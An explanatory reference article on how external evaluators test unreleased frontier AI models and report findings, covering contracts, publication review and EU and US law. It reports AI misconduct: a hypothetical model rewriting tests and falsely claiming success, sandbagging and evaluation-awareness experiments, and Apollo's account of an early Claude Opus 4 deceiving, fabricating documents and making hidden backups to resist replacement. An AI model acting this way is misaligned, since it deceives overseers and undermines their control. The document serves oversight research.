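# Pre-release sharing of outside safety findings with frontier AI developers

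## How a finding travels from an outside tester to the developer

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They test each new model themselves before release, and often also give early access to outside organisations, called external evaluators. This lets the evaluators report problems while the developer can still change the model, add safeguards or postpone the release. Each specific result an evaluator reports is called a finding. Developers later publish some findings in the system card, a document that describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, covers misuse, the safety of the models when they operate a computer or write code, and many ways they might act against their developer's intentions.

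Among the evaluators, METR measures the length of tasks a model can complete on its own, and Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims nobody gave it. Irregular tests models' skill at cyberattacks, and SecureBio tests their knowledge of dangerous biology. Two governments run their own evaluators: the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

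### From the GPT-4 tests to a regular practice

The practice dates from the first half of 2023, when ARC Evals (later METR), a small project inside the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. Barnes, the project's head, wrote in *More information about the dangerous capability evaluations we did with GPT-4* that the tests concerned the ability to gain resources autonomously and evade human oversight. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the testers received several early versions of the model but could not fine-tune them (train them further for particular tasks). They never had the final version, which had a longer context and solved some problems better. They connected GPT-4 to a program that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself, then set it tasks such as phishing a particular person or hiring a human through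 the errand service TaskRabbit. The versions they tried were ineffective at replicating on their own. OpenAI added that a reliable judgement would require ARC to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR later described the work on both companies' models as informal pilots under a non-disclosure agreement, with no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the labs what it had found, and no formal expectation that the results would inform a release decision.

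A year later the practice still seemed rare. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a 2024 post from the blog AI Lab Watch, found only one recent public case of a developer giving an external evaluator access before release. Google DeepMind had shared Gemini models with outside groups, apparently including UK AISI, but did not let them fine-tune the models or test a version without safety training. Outside testing soon grew. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI cites the tests by Apollo and METR in its o1 system card, and for GPT-5 in 2025 it arranged outside tests of autonomy, scheming, laboratory planning and offensive cyber skills. Outside work also expanded from testing models to reviewing risk reports, and METR lists reviews of Anthropic's reports in October 2025 and March 2026. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed an incident in outside testing,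 in which a misconfigured test environment at Irregular had let models reach the public internet, and set out steps to continue independent testing safely.

### One finding, step by step

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator gives a new model 200 programming jobs that it cannot finish honestly, because one of the automated checks supplied with each job is broken. In 18 runs, the model rewrites the broken check so that it passes, then reports success. This finding is about propensity, meaning how readily a model does something, since the model's ability to edit a file is not in doubt.

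The developer and the evaluator first sign an agreement. Its non-disclosure terms let the developer share non-public information, and it usually gives the developer publication review, the right to read and sometimes approve what the evaluator publishes. The evaluator also has to show that it can keep information confidential. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six confidentiality levels that METR marks on documents and chat channels, and one-to-one training in which staff practise answering awkward questions. UK AISI uses one code name for each company and another for each testing exercise.

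The developer then gives the evaluator access to a snapshot, or checkpoint, which is a version of the model saved at one point in its training. A snapshot may differ from the version the public will get, because training continues and safeguards change. The level of access also varies. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access, where the tester sends prompts and reads answers, from grey-box access to some internal signals and white-box access to everything, including the ability to fine-tune. Most evaluators have black-box access or little more. For GPT-5, OpenAI supplied early checkpoints, some of its own results, versions with fewer safeguards and, for several testers, the model's written reasoning, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*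 (2025). In the invented case, the written reasoning matters a good deal because it might show a plan to mislead, or only confusion about which file was which.

UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that the institute designs its experiments and drafts its report, including the form of the headline claims, before it connects the model. Testing begins with quick automated tests. A worrying or surprising result leads to slower manual work, and a large jump in ability brings in expert attackers and sometimes studies with human participants. The 18 rewritten checks would probably show up as an unusually high pass rate, which someone would then investigate by reading transcripts.

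Testers can share preliminary results with the developer at this point, before the report is finished. Google DeepMind's outside testers for Gemini 1.5 Pro checked in regularly with internal teams to present their work and get feedback on what to do next. UK AISI wants technical discussions before and during testing, with access to the developer's internal results for calibration. The developer's staff will want to replicate the finding, for which they need a near-identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of developers, gives these requirements for outsiders repeating a developer's tests, but they apply here too. Replication is difficult because small changes in wording or in the temperature setting, which controls how random the answers are, can change a result,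 and some variation remains whatever the testers do. The developer may also search its own records and reply that it had already seen the behaviour.

Next the developer fixes the problem or decides not to. It might train the behaviour away, add a monitor that catches edited checks, disclose the behaviour and accept it, or hold the release. Developers have published little about how they choose. The most complete account covers gpt-oss, a set of models whose weights OpenAI released for anyone to download. OpenAI had fine-tuned them to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make them, and over several weeks outside assessors reviewed those experiments and recommended changes. OpenAI recorded which recommendations it adopted and explained why it declined the others. This is a good example of how to handle a behavioural finding, though these recommendations were about experimental method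 and did not require OpenAI to decide whether to retrain a model.

If the developer does retrain, the figure of 18 in 200 applies only to the earlier version. Repeating the test on the later version would show whether the behaviour has gone, but the evaluator does not always get the chance. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI says that assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. UK AISI has considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are available earlier and similar enough to the release version, but concedes that how to define "similar" is an open question. Without a retest, readers have an outside result for the earlier version and only the developer's account of the later one, as happened with Apollo's findings on an early Claude Opus 4.

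The last step is the system card, which the developer writes. OpenAI says it reports outside findings there "where possible and relevant", which gives it considerable discretion over what to include. A developer may summarize two hundred transcripts in one sentence. An evaluator can publish a longer account of its own, subject to whatever review it agreed to at the start.

### What a useful report contains

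The report has to identify the snapshot, the prompts and tools, the number of runs, the rate, the models used for comparison and the limits of the test, so that the developer can act on the finding and others can judge it later. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) sets out a similar list, with the most weight on the exact claim that the test was meant to support and the evidence that the result is valid. OpenAI has an interest in how outsiders test its models, but UK AISI, which is itself an outside tester, recommends much of the same list.

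The number of runs matters because a rate alone doesn't show how uncertain it is. Two cases in 20 runs and 18 in 200 give similar rates, 10% and 9%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 30% for the smaller test and about 6% to 14% for the larger.

Prompts and tools affect test results because testers now run a model inside a harness, the surrounding software that supplies tools, memory and retries. The token budget, which limits how much text the model can read and write, also affects them. In a UK AISI test of cyberattack skill, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. OpenAI concludes that such a score is only a lower bound. Scores can also be too high. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some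 successes came from exploiting flaws in the tasks or the scoring, and excluding those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

Another hazard is evaluation awareness, in which a model recognizes, whether or not it says so, that it is being tested. Such a model may behave better than it would in use. Apollo told GPT-5.5, in effect, that high scores might lead its developers to remove abilities or block its release, and checked whether it would answer badly on purpose. It did not, scoring 100% on both versions of one question set and 99.6% on a related task. But in 52% of the samples with that warning, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the written reasoning that the model suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the comparison samples. Reporting the scores alone would have been more reassuring than the evidence allows. OpenAI says its playbook does not settle how outsiders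 should evaluate propensity, so there is no agreed template for a finding like the 18 rewritten checks.

Evaluators have reasons to withhold some details from developers. If test questions and answers end up in training data, the next model can score well from memory, so UK AISI asks for guarantees that the developer will not log its tests, and OpenAI offers to retain no data where an evaluation needs it. But a developer cannot exactly repeat tests it has not seen. UK AISI says it still has to work out with companies how much to share so that they can trust a result and fix the problem without receiving the full method. It was also still deciding how to disclose findings that touch on national security. For these reasons, a short report from a government body is weak evidence that the body found little.

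Testers share some material with the developer but not with the public. When ARC Evals published its work on AI agents, it removed complete transcripts and the more detailed accounts of what its agents did well and badly. *Managing risks of our own work* explains that such details could help others build more dangerous agents. It adds that the creator of Auto-GPT, an early agent program, had said he was inspired by the description of ARC's tests in the GPT-4 system card.

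### When a known result still counts as a success

A finding the developer already had can still matter, depending on why the developer asked for the test. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three purposes for testing. Its report covers practices that member companies use or have considered, so it is a guide to their intentions and doesn't measure how often each practice occurs.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own assessment. A tester can repeat the developer's tests, review whether those tests measure what they are meant to, or check the whole argument from the results to the conclusion that a model is safe. The check succeeds when the tester reaches a finding the developer already had, and a failure to reproduce that finding is alarming.

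Robustness means testing the same safety claims by methods the evaluator chose itself. A known finding is a success here too if the evaluator reached it independently, because the Forum holds that agreement between independent parties using different methods strengthens confidence. The Forum also counts adversarial testing, the attempt to break safeguards, under this purpose, and suggests giving testers a list of known vulnerabilities to avoid redundant effort. The list saves time, but it conflicts with the aim of independent agreement, because an evaluator who has read it and then reports something on it provides weaker evidence.

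Supplementation means lending the developer expertise or staff that it lacks. If a developer hires a biologist because it has none, the biologist adds little by reporting what the company already knew, unless the company had little evidence for its view and wanted someone qualified to confirm it.

### Five ways in which a finding can be new

"We already knew" can mean several things, because the developer may have known only part of the finding. The classification below is original to this reference and uses the invented finding, with further invented details, as its example.

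| What is new | What the developer had | What the outside report adds |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour | No record of rewritten checks | The model rewrites checks and reports success |
| Its rate | A few cases that staff noticed by chance | 18 cases in 200 runs under stated conditions |
| Its cause | The rate, with no explanation | The behaviour disappears when the instructions allow the model to report failure |
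| Its comparison with other developers' models | Figures for its own models only | Two rival models do it in 2 and 5 of 200 runs |
| Its persistence in the final version | Results for the snapshot | The release version still does it in 11 of 200 runs |

People who ask whether outside testing found anything usually mean new behaviour. This is also the hardest kind of finding for an outsider to verify, since only the developer can search its own records. A new rate can matter as much. A developer may reasonably treat a behaviour it has seen twice as a curiosity, but one that appears in 9% of runs is harder to dismiss. Causes are harder to establish, and evaluators who cannot see a model's reasoning are often guessing. Even with that access, Apollo's work on GPT-5.5 could not settle the cause. The model answered honestly, possibly because it suspected a test, but the figures do not prove this.

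External evaluators have a natural advantage in comparing companies' models because they can run the same tests on many of them. METR does this with a shared set of tasks and a common scoring method, and UK AISI builds its baselines by periodically testing publicly available systems. Confidentiality limits what can be shared, since an evaluator with access to two companies' unreleased models cannot freely tell either company about the other's.

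Finding out whether a behaviour persists to release depends more on timing than on skill. A developer may know a behaviour's rate and cause in a March snapshot without knowing whether the model it ships in May still has it. The developer can check this itself, but an outside tester needs access to the release version, which ARC Evals did not have for GPT-4.

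## What contracts and laws say about reporting findings

What an evaluator may publish also depends on whether it tested a snapshot or the released model. In November 2025 OpenAI published what it calls illustrative excerpts from its agreements with outside testers, in an appendix to its account of their work. The excerpts appear to come from at least two agreements, since one calls the tester a "Supplier" and another refers to a "Researcher", so a given tester may have agreed to only some of these terms.

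### What OpenAI's testers agree to

The agreements define confidential information broadly, as anything about OpenAI's business, products, technology or research that the tester learns through the work. They also cover the terms of the agreement itself and the tester's own "work product", which presumably means its data, transcripts and draft report. A tester would have needed permission to publish these clauses, which are public only because OpenAI published them.

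A further clause covers non-public models, defined as any models, versions or snapshots that OpenAI has not released to the general public by the tester's proposed publication date. Their outputs are confidential, and so is anything the tester created or discovered by using them. Because the definition includes snapshots, results from an unreleased snapshot stay confidential even after OpenAI releases the finished model. In the invented case of the 18 rewritten checks, suppose that OpenAI was the developer and released a later version in May. The 18 cases would still be confidential in June, since the public never received the snapshot that produced them.

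The evaluator could repeat its 200 jobs on the released model. Under one excerpt, results in a non-commercial research publication are not confidential if they come from a version that OpenAI has made generally available. The evaluator could therefore publish the release version's figure of 11 in 200, but would need permission to add that the figure had once been 18. Under the supplier terms, the evaluator seems free to publish even the new figure only if it runs the new test outside the contracted work, because all work product needs approval.

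The supplier keeps, or receives back under licence, the right to use its work for research, education and academic publication. The use must not be commercial or reveal confidential information without advance permission, and the supplier must submit it to OpenAI for written approval "prior to any publication or disclosure". "Disclosure" seems to include a private letter to a regulator as well as a blog post.

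The duty of confidence doesn't cover information that is already public through no fault of the tester, that the tester already had, or that the tester rightfully received from someone else. One excerpt also exempts information that people without access to OpenAI's material developed independently, and ends the duty two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets. Two years is a long time to keep a finding confidential when OpenAI may replace the model within months. A developer could also plausibly argue that the details of an unreleased model are trade secrets, so the two-year limit wouldn't apply to them.

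The tester may also disclose what a law or court order requires, but it must first make reasonable efforts to limit the disclosure and obtain confidential treatment, and must let OpenAI take part in the proceeding. This exception doesn't cover a tester that wants to volunteer a warning. If a tester found that a snapshot reliably helps with making a pathogen, it could tell OpenAI at once, but nothing in the excerpts would let it tell a health ministry without OpenAI's written permission. The full agreements may contain an emergency clause that OpenAI did not publish, and some laws protect people who report dangers regardless of what they have signed. Going by the published wording, though, a tester would need a lawyer to determine whether it could warn the ministry.

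The excerpts also do not require OpenAI to respond to a finding. It does not have to reply by a set date, explain why it will leave a behaviour unfixed, or show its records when it says it already knew about the problem.

### Approval by the company under test

OpenAI says it reviews and approves testers' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Both reasons are sensible. Confidentiality matters because unreleased products have commercial value and a careless description of a broken safeguard could help an attacker. A tester who refused to sign a non-disclosure agreement would also probably see less. Review helps accuracy because a tester can be wrong about which snapshot it had or which safeguards were on, and only the developer can correct it. OpenAI cites reports that testers published after its review, including METR's and Irregular's on GPT-5 and Apollo's on o1.

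OpenAI's stated reasons don't fully justify letting it decide whether the public may read the results of tests on its own models, because the power in the excerpts is wider than those reasons require. A developer that wanted only to correct errors and remove secrets could limit its review to those grounds and to a fixed number of days. The excerpts contain no such limits and no way to contest a refusal. OpenAI may never have refused approval because a result was embarrassing, but outsiders can't check, since a report that fails to win approval stays confidential. The published reports show that testers can get approval, but not how often OpenAI withheld it or what testers left out because they expected trouble getting approval.

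Payment can also put pressure on testers. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, although some decline, and says that no payment depends on the results. That addresses the most direct pressure, but a tester may still feel some if it hopes the company will invite it back for the next model.

### Who writes the published summary

For other developers, much of the public evidence consists of short answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices. In mid-2025, the institute asked companies which publication arrangements applied to their evaluators. Companies could select several options, ranging from free publication after release to keeping findings internal.

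OpenAI's answers, which concerned its o3 model, match the contract excerpts on what evaluators may publish. In the system card, OpenAI publishes excerpts that it has agreed on or written with the evaluator, and it has the final say over the content. In some cases it writes its own summary and shows it to the evaluator before release. An evaluator can therefore point out a mistake but cannot require OpenAI to include a sentence it has left out.

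In the survey, Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, ticked the option that would best protect an evaluator's words: an advance commitment to reproduce an independently written report in the model card without redactions. It also ticked three others, including publication after company review. But it wrote that it *intended* to share its model with independent organisations, which it declined to name, so it's hard to tell whether the options it ticked describe contracts or plans. xAI answered that it had commissioned no outside testing before release.

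The Future of Life Institute published a fuller comparison later in 2025, based on newer models, company surveys and the companies' own documents. It found no relevant information on outside testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. The other five described these arrangements:

| Developer and model | May evaluators publish? | Who writes the developer's account? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | After company review and possible redaction | Anthropic summarizes the main findings |
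| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Pre-release findings need approval; independent tests of the released model do not | OpenAI summarizes or prints agreed excerpts, and has the final say |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not stated | Google DeepMind's own experts write the reports |
| xAI, Grok 4 | After company review and possible redaction | Not stated |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Without prior approval once the model is out | Not stated |

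Google DeepMind's process gives the evaluator the least control over the wording. Its outside testers choose their own methods, then hand over their analyses, raw data and materials. Company experts review the model's outputs, rate how severe the harms are and write the reports. One advantage is that the same team applies the same severity scale to everyone's results. But the company does not name the testers individually, so a reader who doubts the account cannot ask them about it.

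Readers may be able to compare Anthropic's summary with whatever the evaluator publishes itself. Anthropic's entry is also the only one that describes anything like a procedure for handling findings. For both the snapshots and the final versions, outside organisations sent Anthropic summaries of their initial findings so that it could reproduce the findings and compare them with its internal investigations. This account covers one model and does not commit Anthropic to following the same process with evaluators of the next.

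Companies supplied many of these answers themselves, and the phrases are too short to settle important details. "Review and possible redaction" might mean that the evaluator can always publish what remains after the company redacts its secrets, or that the company can block publication entirely. OpenAI ticked the redaction option while explaining that pre-release results need prior approval, so at least one company uses the phrase for an arrangement that lets it block publication.

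### METR's 2026 pilot

METR obtained different terms for an assessment of AI agents that developers use inside their own companies. The four participants, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. According to the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR first prepared a private report for each participant. The participants then approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

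No participant had the right to approve that public report. As a courtesy, each received a draft one week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. Under these terms, a company could correct a date or withhold a figure, but it couldn't veto the conclusion. This mattered because the conclusion was unwelcome. The report found that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR calls the terms a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements that required it to submit certain reports for approval.

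The companies could redact or anonymize any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it concedes was a subjective judgement. The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to the conclusions. The statement is useful, and other evaluators could copy it, but it does not show how much is missing. METR says it removed, without marking the places, several interesting details that supported its main claims.

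Participants could also withdraw silently at any point before they approved any non-public information for the report. This protected companies that were wary of an unprecedented process, and fewer might have joined the pilot without it. But a company with an alarming private report would have had the strongest reason to leave, and readers cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and then withdrew.

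METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with the companies, and that this influenced the pilot's design and smaller decisions along the way, even though the companies had no veto. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, which sounds like ordinary editing. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, which is a greater loss because outsiders are unusually well placed to make them.

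METR's summary of the terms doesn't mention any right to warn a government before publication, or any duty for a company to respond to METR's private report. METR writes that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability", and wants clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public.

### Which laws require outside tests

A law can require a developer to arrange outside tests, to disclose them, or to respond to what the testers found. A developer can have one of these duties without the others, though news reports often treat them as a single duty.

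The EU comes closest to requiring outside tests. Its AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risks from the most advanced models that could significantly affect the Union as a whole. Providers can sign a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, to help show that they comply. The code's safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits signatories to having qualified independent evaluators test each model with systemic risk, in addition to the company's own tests. The European Commission notes that this chapter is relevant to only a small number of providers.

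A signatory can skip the outside tests in two cases. The first is when the model is similar to, or safer than, one that already counts as a safe reference. The second is when the signatory searched early for qualified evaluators but failed to appoint any. The code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, the signatory must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but it can still release a new, more capable model that no outsider has tested.

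California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, does not require outside tests. Its main duties, according to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, apply to "large frontier developers", meaning companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a framework that describes, among other things, its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. A company could apparently write that it uses none. If the framework does promise outside tests, the promise becomes enforceable, because a large developer must comply with its own framework. The state's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

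The law's definition of catastrophic risk also limits its reach. It covers only foreseeable risks of contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as expert help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. An outside finding that a model flatters its users or fakes its test results might not involve such a risk. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 have their own definitions and duties, so their requirements can't be inferred from California's terms.

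The US federal government relies on voluntary agreements with developers. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026 that allow it to evaluate their models before and after release. These followed earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, and by then the centre had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers also give the centre versions with reduced safeguards.

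An executive order of 2 June then directed agencies to create a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Under the order, the framework does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

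### What developers must disclose about the tests

Under the EU code, a signatory sends the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees the Act for these models, a Model Report on each model's risks. The code (Samwald and colleagues) requires this report to include any available reports from external evaluators, as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. The evaluators keep control over publication, and including their reports does not mean the company endorses them. The company must explain why it chose its evaluators or, if nobody outside tested the model, justify that under one of the exceptions.

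The AI Office can see more than the summaries. The company must supply all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, along with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the office can ask for more. The company must also describe the access and resources it gave its external evaluators, or arrange for them to send that information to the office directly. With direct reporting, the office could hear the evaluator's own account if the evaluator and the company disagree about whether the access was good enough.

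Timing weakens these provisions somewhat. The company must submit the Model Report when it places the model on the market. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, it can submit the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must give the company's reasons for proceeding and any material changes in the wider risk landscape, but it need not include the evaluators' reports. The office could therefore first read an external report three weeks after the public began using the model.

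Signatories only have to give the public a summary of the Model Report, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary includes high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and safeguards, and signatories can remove sensitive commercial information. Nothing obliges them to publish an evaluator's report in full.

California law requires public disclosure but little detail. A large developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model, and a system card can serve as one. According to the text in AGORA, the report must summarize the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". One sentence naming the evaluators and the subjects they covered would probably satisfy the last requirement. The report has to include outside findings only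 if they were part of the assessments the company carried out under its framework, and even then a summary is enough.

California does prohibit a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, including in the summary, unless the statement is reasonable and made in good faith. This could matter if a system card presented an alarming outside result as reassuring. A developer may redact information to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can and keep the unredacted information for five years. An investigator could then compare the published version with what the company knew.

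The White House completed its voluntary framework for federal tests of AI models in August 2026. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the framework is meant to test the hacking abilities of advanced models. *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the underlying order asks companies to share previews of powerful models before release. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the White House had still not released the text in September. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether a company may contest a government finding, or whether it has agreed to respond to one.

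The federal centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has also become less open about its results. América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, which draws on the Associated Press, reports that Congress began asking in August why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on the safety of certain AI systems. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that a White House office had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others think closer ties to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. The former officials' account doesn't establish that anyone has changed a finding.

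### Whether the developer has to respond

The EU code comes closer to imposing a duty to respond than any other arrangement now in force. A signatory must explain in its Model Report how it decided to proceed, including "whether and how" input from independent external evaluators informed the decision. The code also requires the signatory to take its risk analysis, including the external tests, into account when judging whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the signatory must add safeguards and assess the model again before proceeding.

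How much this would help with the 18 rewritten checks depends on the company's judgement. The company would first have to regard the behaviour as relevant to a systemic risk. An evaluator would have a good argument that it is, because loss of human control over a model is one of the four risks that every signatory must consider. The company could then write that the result agreed with its internal tests and did not change its decision. That would seem to satisfy the reporting requirement, although the AI Office could ask for the internal results. The evaluator has no right to see the company's explanation or receive a reply.

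The duty continues after release. A signatory must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to think its case for acceptable risk no longer holds, for instance because new evidence suggests its assessment was materially inaccurate. An outside finding about the released model could be such evidence.

SB 53 gives some employees, but not outside evaluators, a right to an answer when they report a danger. Under the text in AGORA, a large developer must provide an anonymous channel for staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents to report a serious danger. It must update the person who made the report monthly on the investigation and on what the company has done. Officers and directors must see the reports and responses at least once a quarter, except where a report accuses one of them. A contract with an external evaluator could easily borrow these terms. A monthly update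 would be a modest obligation, but it is more than OpenAI's published excerpts provide.

The American AI Security Act, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in Congress on 10 November 2026, would go much further. According to MeriTalk, it would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before release, along with information about their training and safety tests. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying a model, but they could release it anyway if the government missed its deadline.

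Such a law would require developers to submit to testing and to act on the findings. Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. The bill had gone to two House committees by mid-November, so for now it is only an example of what a binding duty could look like. It would cover findings about propensity only if they bore on one of the listed dangers, which would exclude most of them.

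### Who may warn the government or the public

Once a model is on the EU market, the code protects independent evaluators fairly well (Samwald and colleagues). It requires signatories to give an adequate number of them free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to or safer than a safe reference model. The company must not retaliate against evaluators for testing or publishing if they meet conditions such as respecting user data, not making threats, and following the company's disclosure procedure. That procedure cannot delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after the company learns of the findings, except in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

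These rights apply only to testing after release. The code sets no equivalent limit for an evaluator working on an unreleased snapshot, where a warning could do the most good. Its passage on risk culture says that one sign of a healthy culture is that the company does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that they acquired through work for the company and have reasonable grounds to believe. This wording seems wide enough to include contractors as well as employees, but it appears in a list of examples, so it gives an evaluator less certainty than a separate commitment would.

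California lets any member of the public report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. An evaluator could presumably use this route, but the office must review reports from developers and can choose whether to review those from the public. The statute's definition of an incident, as AGORA reproduces it, is a greater obstacle. Most of the listed incidents involve actual harm. One covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, but it excludes behaviour in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The exclusion is understandable, since evaluators deliberately provoke bad behaviour and the state would otherwise receive a report for every successful test. However, it also means that most of what a pre-release evaluator discovers about deception will not count as an incident.

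The same law forbids developers from using contracts to stop "covered employees" from warning the Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The law does not mention outside contractors, so a METR researcher doing the same work as a member of Anthropic's safety team could not safely assume the same protection.

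Federal agencies have since encouraged earlier reporting, again without requiring it. On 16 October 2026, CAISSI, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published ten practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced AI agents. The agencies use the term "super intelligence" for AI because a recent executive order directs them to, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* summarizes the central definition, under which a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures.

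Unlike California's definition, this one clearly covers the testing of unreleased models. The agencies ask organisations to share control incidents and near-misses with CAISSI and the NSA, and to give the public details as early as feasible where appropriate. An evaluator whose test agent escaped onto the internet would clearly have an incident to report. But if it had signed terms like OpenAI's, it would first need the developer's written permission, because the practices are voluntary and the exception for disclosures required by law would not apply.

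## Apollo Research's warning about an early Claude Opus 4

Developers sometimes give evaluators permission to publish their findings. In May 2025 Anthropic quoted Apollo Research's advice against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4 in the system card for the finished model. Anthropic replied in the card that it had already seen most of the behaviour itself. Apollo later tested the released model too, so outsiders can compare part of Anthropic's reply with an independent result, which is rarely possible.

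### What Apollo tested and found

Anthropic hired Apollo to reduce the risk of blind spots in its own assessment, according to its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Apollo's task was to examine an early snapshot of Opus 4 for abilities and propensities related to sabotage. It largely reused methods from its earlier research on scheming, in which a model is given a simulated job and a goal, then discovers that the people in charge plan something that conflicts with the goal. The model can accept this, object openly, or act covertly, for instance by disabling oversight or copying itself to another server.

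Apollo Research's *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming*, published on 19 June 2025, four weeks after the release, describes three versions of these tests. In the "strong goal nudge" version, the instructions give the model a goal, such as spreading renewable energy, and add that nothing else matters. In the "no nudge" version, they give only the goal. One task, in which a model can deliberately answer questions badly, also has a version with no goal. A model that deceives people after being told that nothing else matters may just be following its instructions too literally, but one that does so without being given a goal is acting on a tendency it acquired in training.

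In the summary Anthropic published, Apollo wrote that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. The snapshot was also more proactive than past models in trying to subvert its developers, and sometimes stuck to a lie when Apollo asked follow-up questions. It could sandbag (perform badly on purpose) when it found that a high score would lead its developers to withdraw it. Apollo saw it try to write self-propagating worms, fabricate legal documents and leave hidden notes for future copies of itself.

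In the most extreme transcript, a fictional company, AgriLife Industries, was about to replace the model. The snapshot wrote a "legally binding" commitment to the animal welfare policy it favoured, with invented approvals from regulators and shareholders and a $5 billion penalty for reversing it. It drafted a press release announcing the policy, made hidden backups of itself, and wrote a program to check every five minutes whether anyone had deleted its files. Apollo Research thought the plan would probably have failed even in this simple setting, partly because the model had misconfigured one of its scheduled jobs. But weaker forms of the behaviour appeared in several other transcripts, including a few with no nudge, which surprised the testers.

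Apollo found that the snapshot was less capable than Claude Sonnet 3.5 (New) and Claude Sonnet 3.7 at sabotaging other AI models, and did not think it capable enough to cause catastrophic harm when it schemed. However, the snapshot deceived so often when deception was useful for reaching a goal that Apollo wrote, "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally".

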